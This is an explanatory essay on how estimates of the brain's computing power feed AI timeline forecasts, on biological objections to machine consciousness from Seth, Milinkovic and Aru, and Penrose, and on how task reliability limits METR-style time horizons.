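The lower end comes from reading printed characters, one of the first tasks that neural networks automated. At a million FLOP per character and 20 characters per second, a year of reading takes about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which Epoch rounds up to 10¹⁵. The upper end comes from Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year. Epoch raises this to 10²⁴ because it considers the brain highly efficient, and allows for a hundredfold error either way.

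The brain figure therefore affects how many machine workers a given stock of computers can support. Epoch puts the computation available for running AI in 2025 at 10²⁸ FLOP a year. Once machines could do the hardest tasks, that amount would replace 10,000 workers at Epoch's brain figure and about 300,000 at Carlsmith's unadjusted one. Without Carlsmith's estimate, Epoch would need another figure for the top of its scale of computing requirements, and could use the measured computation of AI systems doing difficult work.

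GATE relies more heavily on another biological input, the training compute needed to automate every task. Epoch takes this figure, about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, from Cotra's report and gives it a range of eight orders of magnitude. The figure largely determines when full automation arrives in the model. Without it, GATE would have no threshold for full automation until someone estimated one from the performance of existing systems.

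In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's main paper on the safety of advanced AI, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) identify two inputs for a timeline. These are the long, fairly smooth fall in the price of computation and approximate bounds on how much computation the brain performs. They trace forecasts of this kind back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1970 combined an estimate of the brain's size with the trend towards smaller components to predict an intelligent machine in 1993, give or take ten years.

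The paper's planning does not depend on those bounds. Shah and colleagues work from the assumption that powerful AI by 2030 is plausible, and they expect progress to continue because computation and data are growing and algorithms are improving. They cite a 2024 study that found no technical barrier to a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, about 10,000 times GPT-4's. Without the brain figure, they could still say that systems will improve, but they would lose one way of saying how much improvement is enough. They would also lose the forecasts by Moravec, Bostrom and Cotra, which they cite to support a wide range of dates. The range would remain wide because they would still have surveys of AI researchers and an estimate by Tom Davidson based on the history of other technologies.

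In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), Derek Shiller of the research organisation Rethink Priorities uses a figure for the brain to estimate how many digital minds there could be, rather than when they might arrive. He defines digital minds by observable traits such as stable goals, personality and flexible intelligence, and leaves open whether they are conscious. One of his estimates, which needs no figure for the brain, adds up likely uses such as virtual friends and research assistants, and reaches a median of about 1.3 billion digital minds in 2050.

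His other estimate divides the computation available for digital minds by the computation each one needs. In his moderate scenario, the world's AI chips can perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s in 2050. If 0.1% of that goes to digital minds and each needs Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the chips could run about 30 million of them. If each needs only as much as Llama 2, a small language model from 2023, uses to produce 100 tokens a second, the chips could run more than 20 billion.

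Shiller acknowledges that brains do no floating-point arithmetic and that the conversion is rough. He also uses a large language model as a measure, estimating that Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, runs at 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, close to his figure for the brain. But his own formula of two FLOP per weight for each token gives 8 × 10¹³ at 100 tokens a second, so the close match seems to be a mistake. The brain figure is one of several measures he uses. Without it, he would still have the estimate based on uses and his conclusion that demand will probably limit the number of digital minds more than computation will.

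*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) depends least on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Sharma multiplies a civilisation's power supply by the efficiency of its computers to find how much computation it could perform, then divides by 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per brain to express the result in brains. All of humanity's present energy use would support 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s, equivalent to two billion brains. He describes the brain as a rough yardstick, uncertain by at least a factor of ten in each direction. Without it, his totals in FLOP/s would stand, but they would be harder to picture, and he could not compare the energy efficiency of brains and chips.

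### Objections from biology

While forecasters were moving away from comparisons with the brain, several scientists were arguing that machines lack something that brains have. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), suggests that consciousness depends on being alive. Besides passing on signals, neurons take in energy, repair themselves and help to regulate the body, and Seth thinks that feelings arise from this regulation. He also argues that a program can move from one machine to another, whereas a brain's activity can't be cleanly separated from the cells that carry it out. On this view, a simulated brain may feel nothing, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet.

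Seth thinks AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, but he does not deny that they can be capable. He distinguishes intelligence, which concerns what a system does, from consciousness, and warns against assuming that the two come together. His view is close to position B on Penrose's list, which sets no limit on how machines can behave. It would affect a forecast only if one also assumed that some tasks require consciousness.

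Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru accept that the brain computes, but not in the way a digital computer does. They call their view biological computationalism, and they single out three features of computation in brains:

- It mixes discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry.
- Its levels cannot be separated, because the activity of a whole network alters the channels in a single cell and the other way round.
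- The brain's limited energy supply shapes the computation itself.

Milinkovic and Aru conclude that a conscious machine may need a new kind of hardware, and that larger programs on existing chips may not be enough. This too is a claim about consciousness, but it is closer to a claim about capability than Seth's is, because a critic could add that a digital machine cannot reproduce the outputs of such a process, or can do so only with enormous amounts of computation. It might well need that much. If no level of the brain can be left out, a faithful simulation has to include chemistry as well as spikes, and Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for that reach 10²⁵ FLOP/s and beyond. As with the quantum theories, this would push back the date in a forecast that relied on copying a brain, but not in one based on METR's horizons.

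Roger Penrose, in his nineties, has continued to say in interviews that current systems are clever but do not understand what they are doing. Unlike the others, he does mean that machines are limited in what they can do, but his remark has two possible meanings. If understanding includes awareness by definition, a machine might lack it and still give every answer a person would. If understanding affects performance, he is predicting that machines will fail at some tasks, and a forecaster needs to know which ones.

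### Does any task require consciousness?

All three objections therefore affect a forecast of capability only if roughly the same premise is true, namely that some useful outputs require, at least in practice, consciousness or the biology behind it.

Consciousness in people does seem to accompany flexible behaviour, and the best evidence comes from what they can and cannot do without awareness. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex can point to an object they report not seeing, a condition called blindsight, but they usually do so only when asked to guess and seldom use the information on their own initiative. In an experiment by Robert Clark and Larry Squire (1998), people heard a tone and then felt a puff of air in the eye. When the tone was still sounding as the puff came, they learned to blink at the tone whether or not they had noticed the connection. When a gap of half a second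 or more separated the two, only those who had noticed the connection learned to blink. Later researchers disputed how general this result is, but practised skills also tend to run without much attention, while new problems demand it.

Machines have been weak in similar areas. Neural networks need far more examples than people do to learn. Models also did badly on two new METR tasks, designing useful tests and judging philosophical arguments, that most people would say require understanding. A supporter of the premise can argue that training makes machines good at whatever it rewards, and that people need no such training to notice a badly posed question.

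The problem with this case is that it infers what a task requires from how people do it. A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers without any of the conscious attention that people devote to the task. People also plan consciously when they play chess. Shah and colleagues note that systems which outperform people at Go or at predicting protein shapes seem to use methods quite unlike human ones. They looked for but did not find a principled reason for AI to stop improving once it matches the best people, though they describe this evidence as somewhat anecdotal.

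The objectors' own view of current systems also makes their objection harder to defend. If Seth is right that language models are probably not conscious, then whatever they can do is probably possible without consciousness. By 2026 that includes completing hours-long programming tasks and solving mathematical problems that people had failed to solve. Someone could reply that the models must be conscious after all, but that would mean giving up the objection.

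For machines, learning from few examples also looks more like a problem of efficiency than a barrier. A trained language model can often pick up a new task from a handful of examples in its instructions, with no further training. It needed much more text than a person does to reach that point, which matters a great deal in fields where data are scarce. But this gap does not show that consciousness makes the difference. People also start life with a brain shaped by evolution and may have better learning rules, and nobody has shown how much each factor contributes.

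The weakness at judgement also has a more ordinary explanation. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a program can check the answer. Nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. If training is the cause, the gap should narrow as developers find better ways to score open-ended work, whereas if consciousness is the cause, it should remain however good the scoring gets. METR's November results come from a single round of tests and are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations, but later rounds of the same tests could be.

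### What could slow the trend

Unreliability is the most obvious threat to a forecast based on performance. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish about 37% of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 99.99% of the time will finish about 90%. Small improvements in accuracy can therefore make the horizon much longer, but a model that stops becoming more accurate will stop getting better at long tasks.

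The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, compared this pattern to radioactive decay. If a model is equally likely to fail in each successive minute of a task, its chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by one 50% horizon. Its 80% horizon should then be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6 that would be almost four hours, but METR's curve gives 70 minutes, so models must also fail at some fairly short tasks for reasons other than length. The same curve implies a 95% horizon of only about five minutes, although METR has too little data at such high success rates to measure it with confidence. A company that needs work to be right nearly every time can therefore delegate only tasks much shorter than the 50% horizon.

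Mistakes matter less if a model detects them. Kwa and colleagues read failed attempts and found that in 12 of 31, an early version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work. The later model o1 did this in 2 of 32, but gave up too early in 16. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which earlier errors made later ones more likely for models that answer immediately, while a model that reasons before it answers was still fairly accurate after 100 turns. Asking a model to reconsider does not reliably fix mistakes, because the model sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

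Other limits are economic or practical. Growth in computing power may slow, real work may stay messier than the tests, and month-long tasks give developers little feedback for each attempt. METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a bottleneck that would halt progress within 12 months. It has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

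None of these limits depends on facts about synapses. An error rate of one step in a thousand has the same effect on a long task whether a synaptic event is worth one FLOP or a hundred, and whether or not microtubules compute. Brain estimates could become relevant again if the trend stalled and developers had to decide whether much larger networks would revive it. The number of synapses might then suggest a size to try, but it would be a guess about what is sufficient, and the only test would be to train a network of that size.
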